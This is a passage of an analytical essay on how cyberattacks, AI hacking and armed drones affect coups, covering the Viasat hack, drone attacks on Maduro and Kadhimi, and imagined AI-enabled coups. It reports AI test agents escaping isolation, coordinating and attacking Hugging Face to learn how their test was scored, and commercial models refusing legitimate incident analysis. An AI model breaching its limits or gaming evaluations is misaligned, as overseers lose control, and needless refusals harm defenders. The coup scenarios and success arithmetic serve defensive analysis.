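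The reply also leaves out the Guards, who gained more than any other group inside Iran. They did not plan the strike and lost their commander in it, but they were armed, organized and present when the leadership became vacant. They pushed their candidate through a legal procedure, against resistance from more moderate politicians and reportedly against the dead leader's wishes, and their influence has grown since. They didn't need to be faster than anyone else, because no other group in the country could stop them.

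## Cyberattacks on command networks: the Viasat attack of 2022 and AI hacking in 2026

Disrupting a dozen phone towers in Tehran was a small part of a much larger attack. Russia tried something more ambitious on 24 February 2022, the morning it invaded Ukraine and sent troops toward Kyiv. Hackers disabled most of the modems that linked Ukrainian users, including the army and police, to a commercial satellite network. The hack is probably the best real test so far of whether a cyberattack can stop a government from communicating while its enemies try to remove it.

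### The attack and its reach

The network belonged to the American company Viasat and used a satellite called KA-SAT. Government contracts show that it supplied internet connections to Ukrainian military and police units, according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says hostile traffic appeared at 5:02 a.m. Kyiv time and modems gradually began to go offline. At about 6:15 a.m. a larger wave of failures began across Europe and lasted 45 minutes.

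The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept turning. Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023) think the hackers may not have intended such side effects. Britain said Russian military intelligence was almost certainly responsible, and the United States and the European Union also blamed Russia.

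Accounts differ on whether the hack or the invasion came first. MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) follows Western officials in putting the hack first, but the timeline by Kerttunen and colleagues puts the first missile strikes an hour before the hostile traffic. Either way, the largest wave of failures came after the invasion began, so the hack can't have done much to hide the invasion.

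### What Ukraine's commanders used instead

In March 2022 Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, called the Viasat outage "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many journalists took him to mean that the army had lost contact with its units. Months later he told the journalist Kim Zetter that they had misunderstood him. He explained in Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the satellite service was a backup and that the army mainly used landlines, which kept working. The outage had not stopped the country's leaders and forces from coordinating.

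Critics objected that landlines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once the Russians jammed their radios. Zhora also had an obvious reason to play down a Russian success. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told Zetter that it had too little Viasat equipment for the hack to have a huge effect, and that mobile networks never went down. Kerttunen and colleagues also judge that the hack had a limited military effect. Some units at the front may have suffered badly, but there is no good evidence that the government lost command of its forces.

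Jamming seems to have done more damage than hacking. The commander of a Ukrainian tank brigade told The Washington Post that military communications had been "completely paralyzed" at times, and some commanders had to travel to their troops to give orders. The newspaper attributed this to jamming and did not mention the Viasat hack.

Ukraine's leaders, meanwhile, stayed in Kyiv and kept broadcasting. On the second evening of the war, President Volodymyr Zelensky posted a video he had filmed in the street outside his office, with his prime minister and other officials behind him. Like the Turkish president's video call in 2016, it showed every officer and official that the government was still there and that everyone else knew it too.

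Some substitutes for the lost satellite links were available much sooner than others. Landlines and mobile phones worked from the start. Ukraine restored its satellite and internet connections within two days, and Elon Musk's Starlink began providing satellite internet after a Ukrainian minister asked Musk for help on Twitter. Viasat had to ship nearly 30,000 replacement modems, and many terminals were still offline more than two weeks later, according to The National Interest's *Russo-Ukrainian War Highlights Cyber Threats to Satellite Communications*. Starlink later became very important to Ukraine's army, but a government facing a coup cannot wait two days, so it needs substitutes that are already in place.

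Russian units later lost access to the unauthorized Starlink terminals they had been using to coordinate infantry, drones and artillery. Ukrinform's *Russia Scrambles to Restore Connectivity as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield C2* reports that blocking these terminals weakened command at the level of individual units. razomua.media's *Starlink shutdown weakened enemy communications* reports that the effect was strongest within 20 kilometres of the front, and that the Russians tried to compensate with fibre-optic lines and Wi-Fi links. Both outlets are Ukrainian and may exaggerate, but it makes sense that these units suffered more than Ukraine did from the Viasat attack, because they lost the main link between their weapons while Ukraine lost a backup.

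Whoever runs a network can refuse to serve some of its users, so no one had to hack Starlink to do this. Myanmar's generals used the same power, backed by the threat of force, when they ordered telecom companies to shut down the internet in 2021. Hacking is mainly useful to people who don't have this power.

### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has a theory of why cyberattacks so often achieve less than people expect. As Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma*, explains, hackers work by secretly exploiting weaknesses in systems that other people designed. This makes hacking resemble the work of spies more than an air raid, and it forces hackers to trade three things against one another:

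- Speed is the time from starting work on an operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity is how badly the operation affects each target and how many targets it affects.
- Control is the hackers' hold over the systems they have entered and over what happens as a result.

Maschmeyer argues that hackers can maximize at most two of speed, scale and control. A faster operation leaves less time to study the target, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. A larger one affects more systems, and any of their owners might notice. More control requires more preparation or fewer targets. He tested the theory on five operations against Ukraine that investigators attribute to Russia.

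| Operation | Preparation | Result | Duration of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption of its computers | Up to 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power cuts | Up to 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power cuts, less severe than planned | Up to 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destruction of data at businesses in Ukraine and abroad | Lasting |
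| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Locked data at about 200 targets, mostly in Russia | Temporary |

NotPetya, self-spreading malicious software, did the most damage and cost Ukraine about 0.5 percent of its GDP that year. But it spread far beyond what its makers could track, and the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, then spent twice as long building a successor, BadRabbit, which was easier to control but achieved almost nothing. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations alone probably cannot change a regime, except perhaps when the hackers have exceptional skill and luck.

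Five operations, four of them by the same group, are a small sample. Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the verdict that cyber operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer replied in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. Few goals are more important or, on the night of the attempt, more urgent than taking over a government.

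But Maschmeyer's evidence is less discouraging for coup plotters than his conclusion. He measured the operations against Russia's aim of keeping Ukraine from aligning with the West, which a six-hour power cut could hardly affect. A seizure of power may need only a few hours. If Turkey's plotters had silenced every broadcaster and telephone for six hours from 10:30 p.m., they would have blocked the prime minister's statement and the president's call. A 75-minute outage would have blocked the statement but not the call, which came later.

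Plotters also choose their own date, so slow preparation is less of a problem for them than for a government reacting to a crisis. They could take a year or two to prepare, giving up speed for more intensity and control. But the longer they take, the more likely someone is to find the intrusion. While a power company can simply remove hackers it discovers, a government that finds them in its army's telephone system will ask who put them there, and the coup may fail as a result.

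Another difficulty is Hurel's point about Caracas that, once fighting has begun, bombing is more certain to work than hacking. In her RUSI commentary, she sees more value in hacking for reconnaissance and to cause confusion as forces first deploy, and cites Sandworm's coordination of power disruptions with missile strikes in Ukraine in 2022. Most coup plotters don't need to bomb anything, because they can send soldiers to a telephone exchange, as Myanmar's generals did.

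Hacking still has two advantages over soldiers with wire cutters. A hacked network may be easier to restore than a wrecked one, and new rulers need working telephones the next morning. Hacking could also let plotters recruit fewer people, which would reduce the risk of a leak like the one in Turkey. It would therefore be most useful to a group with few soldiers, but that group would also have few soldiers to occupy the capital once the telephones stopped working.

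### What AI has changed so far

AI has probably loosened the limit on speed the most. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) measures how long criminal hackers take to move from the first computer they enter to others in the same network. The average was 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Uren points out that the average had already fallen from almost 100 minutes in 2021 to 48 minutes in 2024. The decline began before today's AI models, so AI is not its only cause. But the average fell faster in 2025, by about 40 percent, and Uren thinks AI assistants are part of the reason.

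CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when they look alarming. Its half-hour figure also covers only the time intruders take to spread once they are inside a network. It excludes the time they need to choose a target and get in, and the time they would need to shut the whole network down. It therefore doesn't show that a plotter could disable a country's telephones in half an hour.

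AI has also become much better at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. On a test called CyberGym, language models found under 20 percent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). This matters for Maschmeyer's trilemma because searching for usable flaws is one of the main reasons careful operations take so long.

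Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them, and fixing is much slower. By October 2026 Anthropic's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in important software, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000. VulnCheck calculated in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that by early November the total was 37,966, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed. About 12,000 findings and 15 fixes had been added since September.

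Those numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It omits repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Many of the 37,966 findings are also unconfirmed. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a more useful count of 629 confirmed repairs for 5,087 flaws in open-source software, or about 12 percent. It also reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems. An organization that runs its own software and has enough staff can evidently repair it quickly.

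The security of a government's telephone exchanges and police radios therefore depends heavily on who maintains their software. If AI finds a flaw in spring and nobody has repaired it by autumn, an attacker who finds it independently can still use it. So far, attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to the company and knew of attackers exploiting only two.

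### Seven hundred agents and one company

An attack in July 2026 shows what many AI systems can do together. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, programs in which a model carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and some assigned work to others.

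About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how OpenAI's test was scored. They recognized that the attack was not part of their tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that hundreds were taking part within hours of one agent finding a way in. Few governments could put 700 skilled human hackers on one target at such short notice.

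The damage was fairly limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the agents reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no sign that they had altered its public models. Because the agents were looking for information rather than trying to shut the company down, the case provides little evidence of how much disruption they could have caused.

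The company's response was partly encouraging for defenders. AI software flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then took hours, rather than the usual days, to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. But the attack began on a Saturday, and the following Thursday the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so noticing it probably took at least a day. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, even at weekends. The company could tolerate a day's delay in discovering stolen data, but a government that took a day to notice a coup would be too late to stop it.

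Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which were among the best available, but they refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company had to use a freely available model on its own computers. A government's cyber defenders could lose hours the same way unless they have arranged for a suitable model beforehand.

In Maschmeyer's terms, the agents had speed and could work on many things at once, but nobody controlled them. He had warned that attackers can lose control of their own tools, as the makers of NotPetya did. Software that chooses its own targets increases this risk. If a plotter set a thousand agents to work on a country's communications, one of them might attack something conspicuous a week too early. Models that follow instructions more reliably may remove this problem, but for now AI seems to loosen the limits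 on speed and scale much more than the limit on control.

### From one company to a whole state

A government has many more ways to communicate than a company does. Its officials can use several mobile networks, landlines, the internet, satellite links, police radio, military radio and broadcasters. Different organizations run these systems with different equipment. An attack may fail if it leaves even one of them working.

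An invented example shows how quickly the difficulty grows with the number of systems. Suppose a government can reach its forces over ten separate systems. For each system, hackers have a 95 percent chance of keeping their intrusion secret until the night of the coup, and then a 90 percent chance that the attack works. The chance that all ten intrusions stay secret is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The chance that all ten attacks then work is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. The plotters therefore have about a 21 percent chance of cutting off all ten systems.

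The same arithmetic can favour AI, because a modest improvement against each system compounds across all ten. If a better model raised both chances to 99 percent, the plotters' chance of silencing all ten would rise from 21 to 82 percent.

The calculation treats the ten systems as independent, which they rarely are. Several may share a power supply or use the same supplier's software, so one successful attack could disable more than one. Viasat's network, for example, carried traffic for soldiers, police officers, households and wind turbines. A government that counts each telephone company as a separate backup may therefore overestimate how many backups it has.

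Even if all electronic communication fails, leaders can still send couriers and meet face to face. Ukrainian commanders whose radios were jammed drove to their troops. In a capital city at night, a minister could send cars to most of the important barracks within an hour, which would still leave time to respond to a seizure as slow as South Korea's. Soldiers' field radios also keep working if the telephone network fails, unless the attacker has jammers nearby.

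A president on television can address every commander at once, but a commander who gets a letter by courier doesn't know whether the others got the same orders to fight. Plotters who silenced everyone except their own radio station would therefore have nearly the monopoly that plotters had in the 1960s. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing in advance what each unit should do if the telephones fail, so that a loyal commander would know the others' orders.

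Hackers also need to have access before the attack begins. Those who enter a network in March may lose access by June because its owner has updated the software or replaced the equipment. The more systems they need, the more access they have to maintain at the same time, and plotters often change the date of a coup. The US force that captured Maduro waited about four weeks for the right night. AI could help by checking access to every system and restoring it where it has been lost, perhaps within hours. Greater speed may help plotters most here, because they could change their plans without giving up the attack.

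Defenders can also use AI. A state can start now to look for weaknesses in its own networks, years before anyone attacks them. It also has lawful access to those networks and knows how they fit together, which hackers have to work out from outside. If both sides have similar models and the state uses them, its position may even improve. But flaws in open-source software get fixed slowly, which is a reason to doubt that most states will use this advantage well.

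### A model that nobody else has

Most of the defenders' advantages depend on finding roughly the same flaws as the attackers. If the attackers have a far better model than anyone else, it might find flaws that the defenders' models miss and therefore leave unrepaired. It might also learn an unfamiliar system well enough in days to avoid a mistake like NotPetya's. Thousands of copies could study every telephone company, ministry and army network at once, and no human accomplice would have to know the plan. Such a model might loosen all three of Maschmeyer's limits together, because skill can replace some of the time hackers now spend on preparation.

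Exclusive access of this kind has already existed. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by early June. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start, and it has since widened access. But for a time, the company and its chosen partners could find flaws that others probably could not. A company executive or government official who secretly turned such a model against his own country would have had the same lead.

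It is hard to predict how long a lead would last. CyberGym scores rose from under 20 to over 85 percent in less than two years, so even a lead of a few months could mean a large difference in ability. But with progress this fast, rivals may also catch up within months, and the plotters would have to find software flaws, enter every network and launch the coup before then. They would also have to hide a lot of computing from colleagues at the company or ministry that owned the model.

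The people most likely to have exclusive access to a superior hacking model may not need it to shut down communications. A president who attempts a self-coup can often order telephone companies to shut down, as Iran's government did nationwide during a war. The model would be most useful to him against systems he cannot command, such as a foreign satellite network or, in future, an army's automated weapons. A company executive or a small group of officers would gain much more from it, since they have no lawful power over any network.

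A sufficiently superior model could probably attack many systems at once without long preparation. It would have much less effect on couriers, field radios, or plans that people already know by heart, as South Korea's lawmakers did.

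## Armed drones against political leaders: from the 2018 Caracas attempt to autonomous weapons

If a government loses its telephones, its leaders can still drive to the nearest barracks. Plotters who want nobody left to give orders would have to remove the leaders, and small armed drones look like a cheap way to do it. Attackers sent explosive drones at Venezuela's president in 2018 and Iraq's prime minister in 2021. Both men escaped unhurt, but drones have since become much more capable.

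### Caracas, August 2018

On 4 August 2018, Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, whom US forces captured in January 2026, was speaking at a military parade in Caracas. According to AFP's *Timeline of Venezuelan president 'drone attack'* (2018), he was warning drivers that they might lose subsidized fuel, then looked up at the sound of an explosion overhead. BBC's *Venezuela President Maduro survives 'drone assassination attempt'* reports that live television showed dozens of soldiers running away before the transmission cut off. Minutes later, the information minister said that drones carrying explosives had caused the blasts. The authorities said seven soldiers were injured.

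According to the official account relayed by WOLA (2018), electronic interference sent one of two commercial drones off course, and the other crashed into an apartment building two blocks away. MPR News' *Venezuelan government claims drone strikes targeted Maduro* (2018) reported that some people at the scene disputed the government's version. Some critics suspected Maduro of staging the attack as an excuse for a purge. David Smilde, who follows Venezuela for the Washington Office on Latin America, thought the attack looked amateurish and did not appear to be staged. He is probably right, since a government staging a show of strength would be unlikely to broadcast its own National Guard scattering.

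Maduro blamed Colombia, which called the accusation baseless. The next day his government announced six arrests, and two opposition parties asked for an independent investigation, according to Stratfor's *What's the deal behind the supposed drone attack* (2018). No military unit tried to exploit the confusion, and Maduro stayed in power for more than seven years afterward.

### Baghdad, November 2021

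Militias backed by Iran disputed the result of Iraq's October 2021 election. Early on 7 November, three small quadcopter drones flew at the home of Prime Minister Mustafa al-Kadhimi in Baghdad's fortified Green Zone, according to USIP's *Role of Iran Proxies in Kadhimi Attack*. Iraqi officials said security forces shot down two of them and the third hit the house. The attack wounded six or seven guards. It was the first attack on a sitting Iraqi prime minister, as MEES (2021) noted.

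Kadhimi went on television soon afterwards to call for calm. BusinessLIVE's *Iraq leader condemns ‘cowardly’ drone attack on his home* (2021) reports that his office then released footage of him chairing a meeting of his top security commanders. This served the same purpose as the Turkish president's video call in 2016. That evening he said he knew who was responsible and would expose them, according to DW's *Iraqi prime minister survives assassination attempt*.

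The head of US Central Command blamed groups linked to Iran that had lost influence in the election. The Washington Institute's *Muqawama Meltdown, Part 2* concludes that whoever operated the drones had probably carried out earlier attacks, since US defences in Baghdad had shot down a nearly identical drone in July. But Hadi al-Ameri, who led one of the largest Iran-backed groups, condemned the attack, as did the former prime minister Nouri al-Maliki. They may have been protecting themselves, but their public disapproval still made it harder for anyone to benefit from the attempt. Kadhimi remained in office until October 2022, when parliament approved a successor.

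### How much drones decide for themselves

The war in Ukraine has changed what drones can do. Drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes there, according to former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted by Thomas (2026) in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. That figure doesn't show how many of the drones act without a pilot. It helps to assess their autonomy separately for navigation, target recognition and the decision to attack.

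Navigation is the most routine of these. AI helps drones hold and correct their course when jamming cuts off satellite positioning or the link to the operator, according to the Ukrainian news agency УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026). Recognition is also in regular use. A user told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that software can spot a target from a kilometre away, before the operator sees it, and mark it with a small square on the screen.

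People still make most decisions to attack. УНН reports that autonomous technology cannot yet fully replace an operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, writes that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but thinks hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be in use within a few years. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

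In July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a gas station in Zaporizhzhia crashed into a wall and killed three civilians, Kramer (2026) reported for The New York Times. Ukrainian officials found a commercial Nvidia computer in the wreckage but no antenna. According to *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, the drone could find and attack the type of object it was programmed to spot, probably propane tanks.

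The label "fully autonomous" in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) needs some qualification. Operators had sent the drone toward that particular gas station, according to *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026). A person chose the place, and software chose the object and attacked. The drone was still an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because nobody made a further decision and it had no antenna through which anyone could have called it back. The drone also failed to get round a building.

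Outsiders can't easily tell how much human control remains elsewhere. Ukraine and Russia both have software that collects sightings from drones and gives a commander options for strikes, and both countries say the commander chooses. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that it is impossible to find out how far this is true, and that commanders under time pressure often do what the AI suggests.

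Recognizing a propane tank is also much easier than recognizing a particular minister, because tanks stand in the open and look the same every day. In a collection from West Point's Modern War Institute (2025), Jules Hurst argues that machine-learning systems identify things reliably only in conditions like those they were trained in. One of his examples dates from 2019, and newer models cope better with unfamiliar conditions. But a person indoors, in a car or in a crowd is still hard for any camera to identify.

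### From one leader to many

People fear that a drone strike could remove most of a government within minutes, which would be a much larger attack than those in Caracas and Baghdad. The attackers would have to know where every target was at the chosen moment, reach each location and get past its guards and walls. They would also have to strike all the targets at once, before the first attack warned the others.

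The attackers in both real cases could find their target easily, because Maduro was on television and Kadhimi was at his official residence. They failed to get through the protection. With twenty targets, however, finding them all would probably be the main obstacle. Ministers and generals travel, change plans and stay with relatives. Turkey's plotters lost track of a single president on holiday. Israel had years of camera footage from Tehran, and its best opportunity still depended on a meeting that brought several leaders together.

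AI would make finding targets much easier, but mainly for people who already have access to phone records, cameras and informants, as Israel's intelligence services had to all three. A president attempting a self-coup might have that access too and, unlike Yoon in South Korea, would not need cooperative officials to run the search. A few dissident colonels with an excellent model but no data would still have to guess where their targets were.

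Autonomy would help more with acting everywhere at once. If each drone needs its own pilot, twenty simultaneous attacks need at least twenty people who can keep a secret. Autonomous drones would need fewer. AI would help less with the other two parts. Small drones have a limited range and load whatever software they run, and a leader inside a solid building is hard to reach even if the drone knows exactly where he is.

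### The arithmetic of removing twenty officials

Suppose a plot can succeed only if it removes 20 officials, and each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of removing all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. On average, the plot would remove 18 and leave two free. Ninety percent is also generous, since both drone attacks on heads of government failed, as did the commando raid on Turkey's president.

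The result depends heavily on the assumptions. All the figures in the table are invented, and each attempt has a 90 percent chance overall except in the last row.

| Officials the plotters must remove | How the attempts are related | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All of 5 | Independent | 59% |
| All of 20 | Independent | 12% |
| All of 50 | Independent | 0.5% |
| At least 18 of 20 | Independent | 68% |
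| At least 16 of 20 | Independent | 96% |
| All of 20 | A 5% risk that a leak foils every attempt, otherwise independent | 32% |
| All of 20 | All succeed or all fail together | 90% |
| All of 20 | The first 10 attempts warn the other 10 officials, and each later attempt then has a 50% chance | 0.03% |

How many officials the plotters must remove depends on what the survivors could do. If the last two of 20 are junior ministers whom no garrison would obey, removing 18 is enough and the plotters' odds are good. If one of those two is the lawful successor and can reach the army, even 19 may be too few. In Tehran, the surviving politicians formed an interim leadership.

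Whether the attempts are independent matters just as much. If we know only that each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of removing all 20 officials could be anywhere from zero to 90 percent. Real attempts share causes of success and failure. One informer can foil them all, as an army major nearly did in Turkey before the coup attempt began, and one meeting can put several targets in the same room. The leak in the table raises the plotters' chance from 12 to 32 percent because the overall chance of removing each official stays at 90 percent. Some of the failures now fall on the same night, which leaves more nights on which every attempt succeeds.

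Twenty drones running the same software would probably share its faults, whereas twenty teams of soldiers would make different mistakes. Automation might therefore make a plot more likely either to succeed completely or to fail completely. Small gains in reliability would also compound, as they do for hackers attacking ten communication systems. If each of 20 independent attempts had a 99 percent chance of success, the chance that all 20 would succeed would be 82 percent. No drone has come near 99 percent reliability against protected leaders.

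### Killing and detention

The calculation treats death and arrest alike, but they require different means. An armed drone can kill someone, but it can't search a house or detain a minister. Detention takes guards, transport and a secure place. If each of the 20 officials needs four guards at a time, in three shifts, the plotters need 240 guards. That is four times the number of paratroopers who took over Dahomey in 1967, and any of the guards might reveal the plot beforehand or change sides afterwards.

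Plotters need fewer guards if they hold captives together, as Myanmar's army did when it confined about 400 lawmakers to one compound, but rescuers then have only one place to attack. Ground robots could replace the guards only if they could control a frightened or resisting person without killing them. Fedorov has called for an "Army of Robots", but robots that can fight from a trench may be useless for guarding captives.

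A captive is worth this trouble because he can resign or order his forces to surrender, and undecided officers may welcome an order that lets them stop fighting. In both Gabon and Myanmar, the plotters wanted the president they had captured to resign. Holding captives also deters a counter-attack, since loyal troops might kill the people they were trying to free.

Killing a president, unlike detaining him, settles whether he can still govern, and the law then usually names a successor. After Maduro was detained, Venezuela's supreme court had to decide whether his absence was temporary. Killing a president also gives the remaining officials more reason to fight because, like the palace guard in the earlier example, they may expect no mercy if they surrender.

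Captives are less useful than these arguments suggest if they refuse to cooperate, as Myanmar's president did, or if someone rescues them, as French troops did in Gabon. A plotter may prefer to kill a leader if he fears a rescue, or if he needs little cooperation afterwards because he commands the kind of drone army some writers imagine. But most plotters need other officers to accept them, and the drones now in use would be much more helpful for killing leaders than for holding them captive.

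### Protection

Defenders have shot down small drones in Baghdad and, if the official account is right, stopped others in Caracas with electronic interference. Interfering with the radio link will be less useful against drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia, which had no such link, so defenders will have to rely more on physical defences. The Modern War Institute's collection contains four articles on countering drones, including one on the return of anti-aircraft guns.

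Strong buildings and bunkers protect only leaders who reach them in time, and Khamenei did not. Separating officials works without warning and makes it harder to strike all of them, since attackers must find and reach more places. In the table, this moves attackers away from the row in which all attempts succeed or fail together. However, a government whose members never meet will work badly, and a leader who stays hidden may lose authority, as may have happened to Iran's new supreme leader.

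Kadhimi's television appearance was a simpler form of protection for his government, though it could not have stopped a drone. It kept a failed attack from looking like a change of power. A government can prepare by deciding beforehand how surviving leaders will show that they are alive and in charge. Convincing fake videos will make that harder, because officers may need a way to check that the person on the screen is real.

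### International rules in 2026

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In November 2026 a conference in Geneva again failed to start treaty negotiations, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

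A campaign group counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared. He concludes that Russia and the United States can each still veto binding rules. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate.

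A treaty would do little to deter plotters, because anyone planning a coup is already prepared to commit serious crimes. But it could affect which weapons their country has when they try. The Red Cross wants rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. If armies built their weapons that way, someone who ordered an attack on his own government would still need people to carry it out, and some of them might refuse, as officers did in Seoul.

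## Three imagined coups carried out by AI

Officers in Seoul could refuse the president's orders because he needed people to carry them out. Davidson and colleagues imagine coups in which the plotters need hardly anyone. They assume AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and they considered such AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Three of their stories are useful to compare because AI does a different job in each.

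In the drone coup, a company automates all its work, from AI research to manufacturing, and builds a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones to "neutralise key military and government officials". He then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

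In the hacked army scenario, a government has centralized AI development, and only the president and a few officials can use the best hacking AI. The army has been replacing soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the hacking AI to break into many of the army's AI systems at once, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

In the false adviser scenario, the army still consists mostly of people, but nearly all of them take strategic advice from the same AI system. A group of senior officers hacks it so that it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The officers then occupy key buildings, and no one in the army seriously resists.

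The drone coup relies mainly on speed, because the drones must reach the officials before the officials can respond. The president with the hacked army relies on having the force itself, and the officers with the false adviser rely on controlling what soldiers believe.

### What the plotters need beforehand

| | Drone coup | Hacked army | False adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated armed forces | Not needed, but robots must be able to make weapons without human workers | Needed in large numbers | Not needed |
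| Exclusive access to stronger AI | The chief executive, for research and manufacturing | The president and a few officials, for hacking | A few officers, for hacking |
| Shared software | Not needed | The same flaws in many kinds of weapon | One adviser that most of the army uses |
| Human helpers | Almost none | Almost none | Officers who know the plan and troops to occupy buildings |

Many of an army's systems could plausibly share the same flaws. Davidson and colleagues point out that one developer's AI might design most of these systems and, if rushed, reuse the same software in many of them. A few flaws could then make most of the force vulnerable.

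The automated army is still a long way off in late 2026, although the United States is spending heavily on it. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unify military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It should start work late in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*), and an internal memo sets the first deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth also wants $50 billion to mass-produce autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). The Navy created a centre in September to work out how it will use unmanned systems in battle (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center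 in Virginia*).

Most of these machines are built to fly, sail or strike. Robots that could replace a soldier at a door or a checkpoint are much less advanced. The Independent (Uganda) (2026) describes Phantom, a humanoid robot whose makers want it to use "any kind of weapon that a human can". In April 2026 they were still testing it in factories and dockyards, and they had $24 million in research contracts with the US military. A president who hacked every autonomous weapon in today's US military would gain many drones but almost no robots that could hold a building.

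The false adviser scenario is closer to today's conditions because it needs no robots. US forces already use Maven to plan strikes. But an officer who uses software to rank targets doesn't necessarily rely on it to decide which government to obey.

### The drone coup

In the first hours, AI would guide many drones to many officials at once. The earlier arithmetic about removing 20 officials applies here, and so does the problem that one surviving successor may be enough to organize resistance. The company would also have lost some surprise, since its coup begins after the government has started legal action against it.

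Davidson and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that antitrust cases often take years and that a company that already owns suitable factories could convert them quickly. They consider it riskier and less plausible for a chief executive to build a secret army from the start. The speed of the strike therefore depends on years of visible industrial growth that nobody treated as a military threat.

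The harder problem would be getting soldiers to accept the new ruler after the strike. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that interviewed Davidson on its podcast, estimates, based on history, that perhaps 10,000 obedient military drones could seize power. But the small forces in Dahomey and Ghana met little resistance. Soldiers would have much less reason to accept a businessman whose drones had just attacked their commanders than to accept a popular airman or their own chief of staff, and they would still be armed.

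The company might have such advanced weapons that the army's reaction would not matter. In the story, it invents years' worth of technology in months, while the Pentagon is still trying to speed up its historically slow process for buying counter-drone weapons (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Davidson told Filan that a coup with newly built weapons depends on accepting the more "sci-fi-esque claims" about superintelligent AI. If those claims are right, the chief executive could defeat the army in open battle and would hardly need to catch its leaders by surprise.

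### The hacked army

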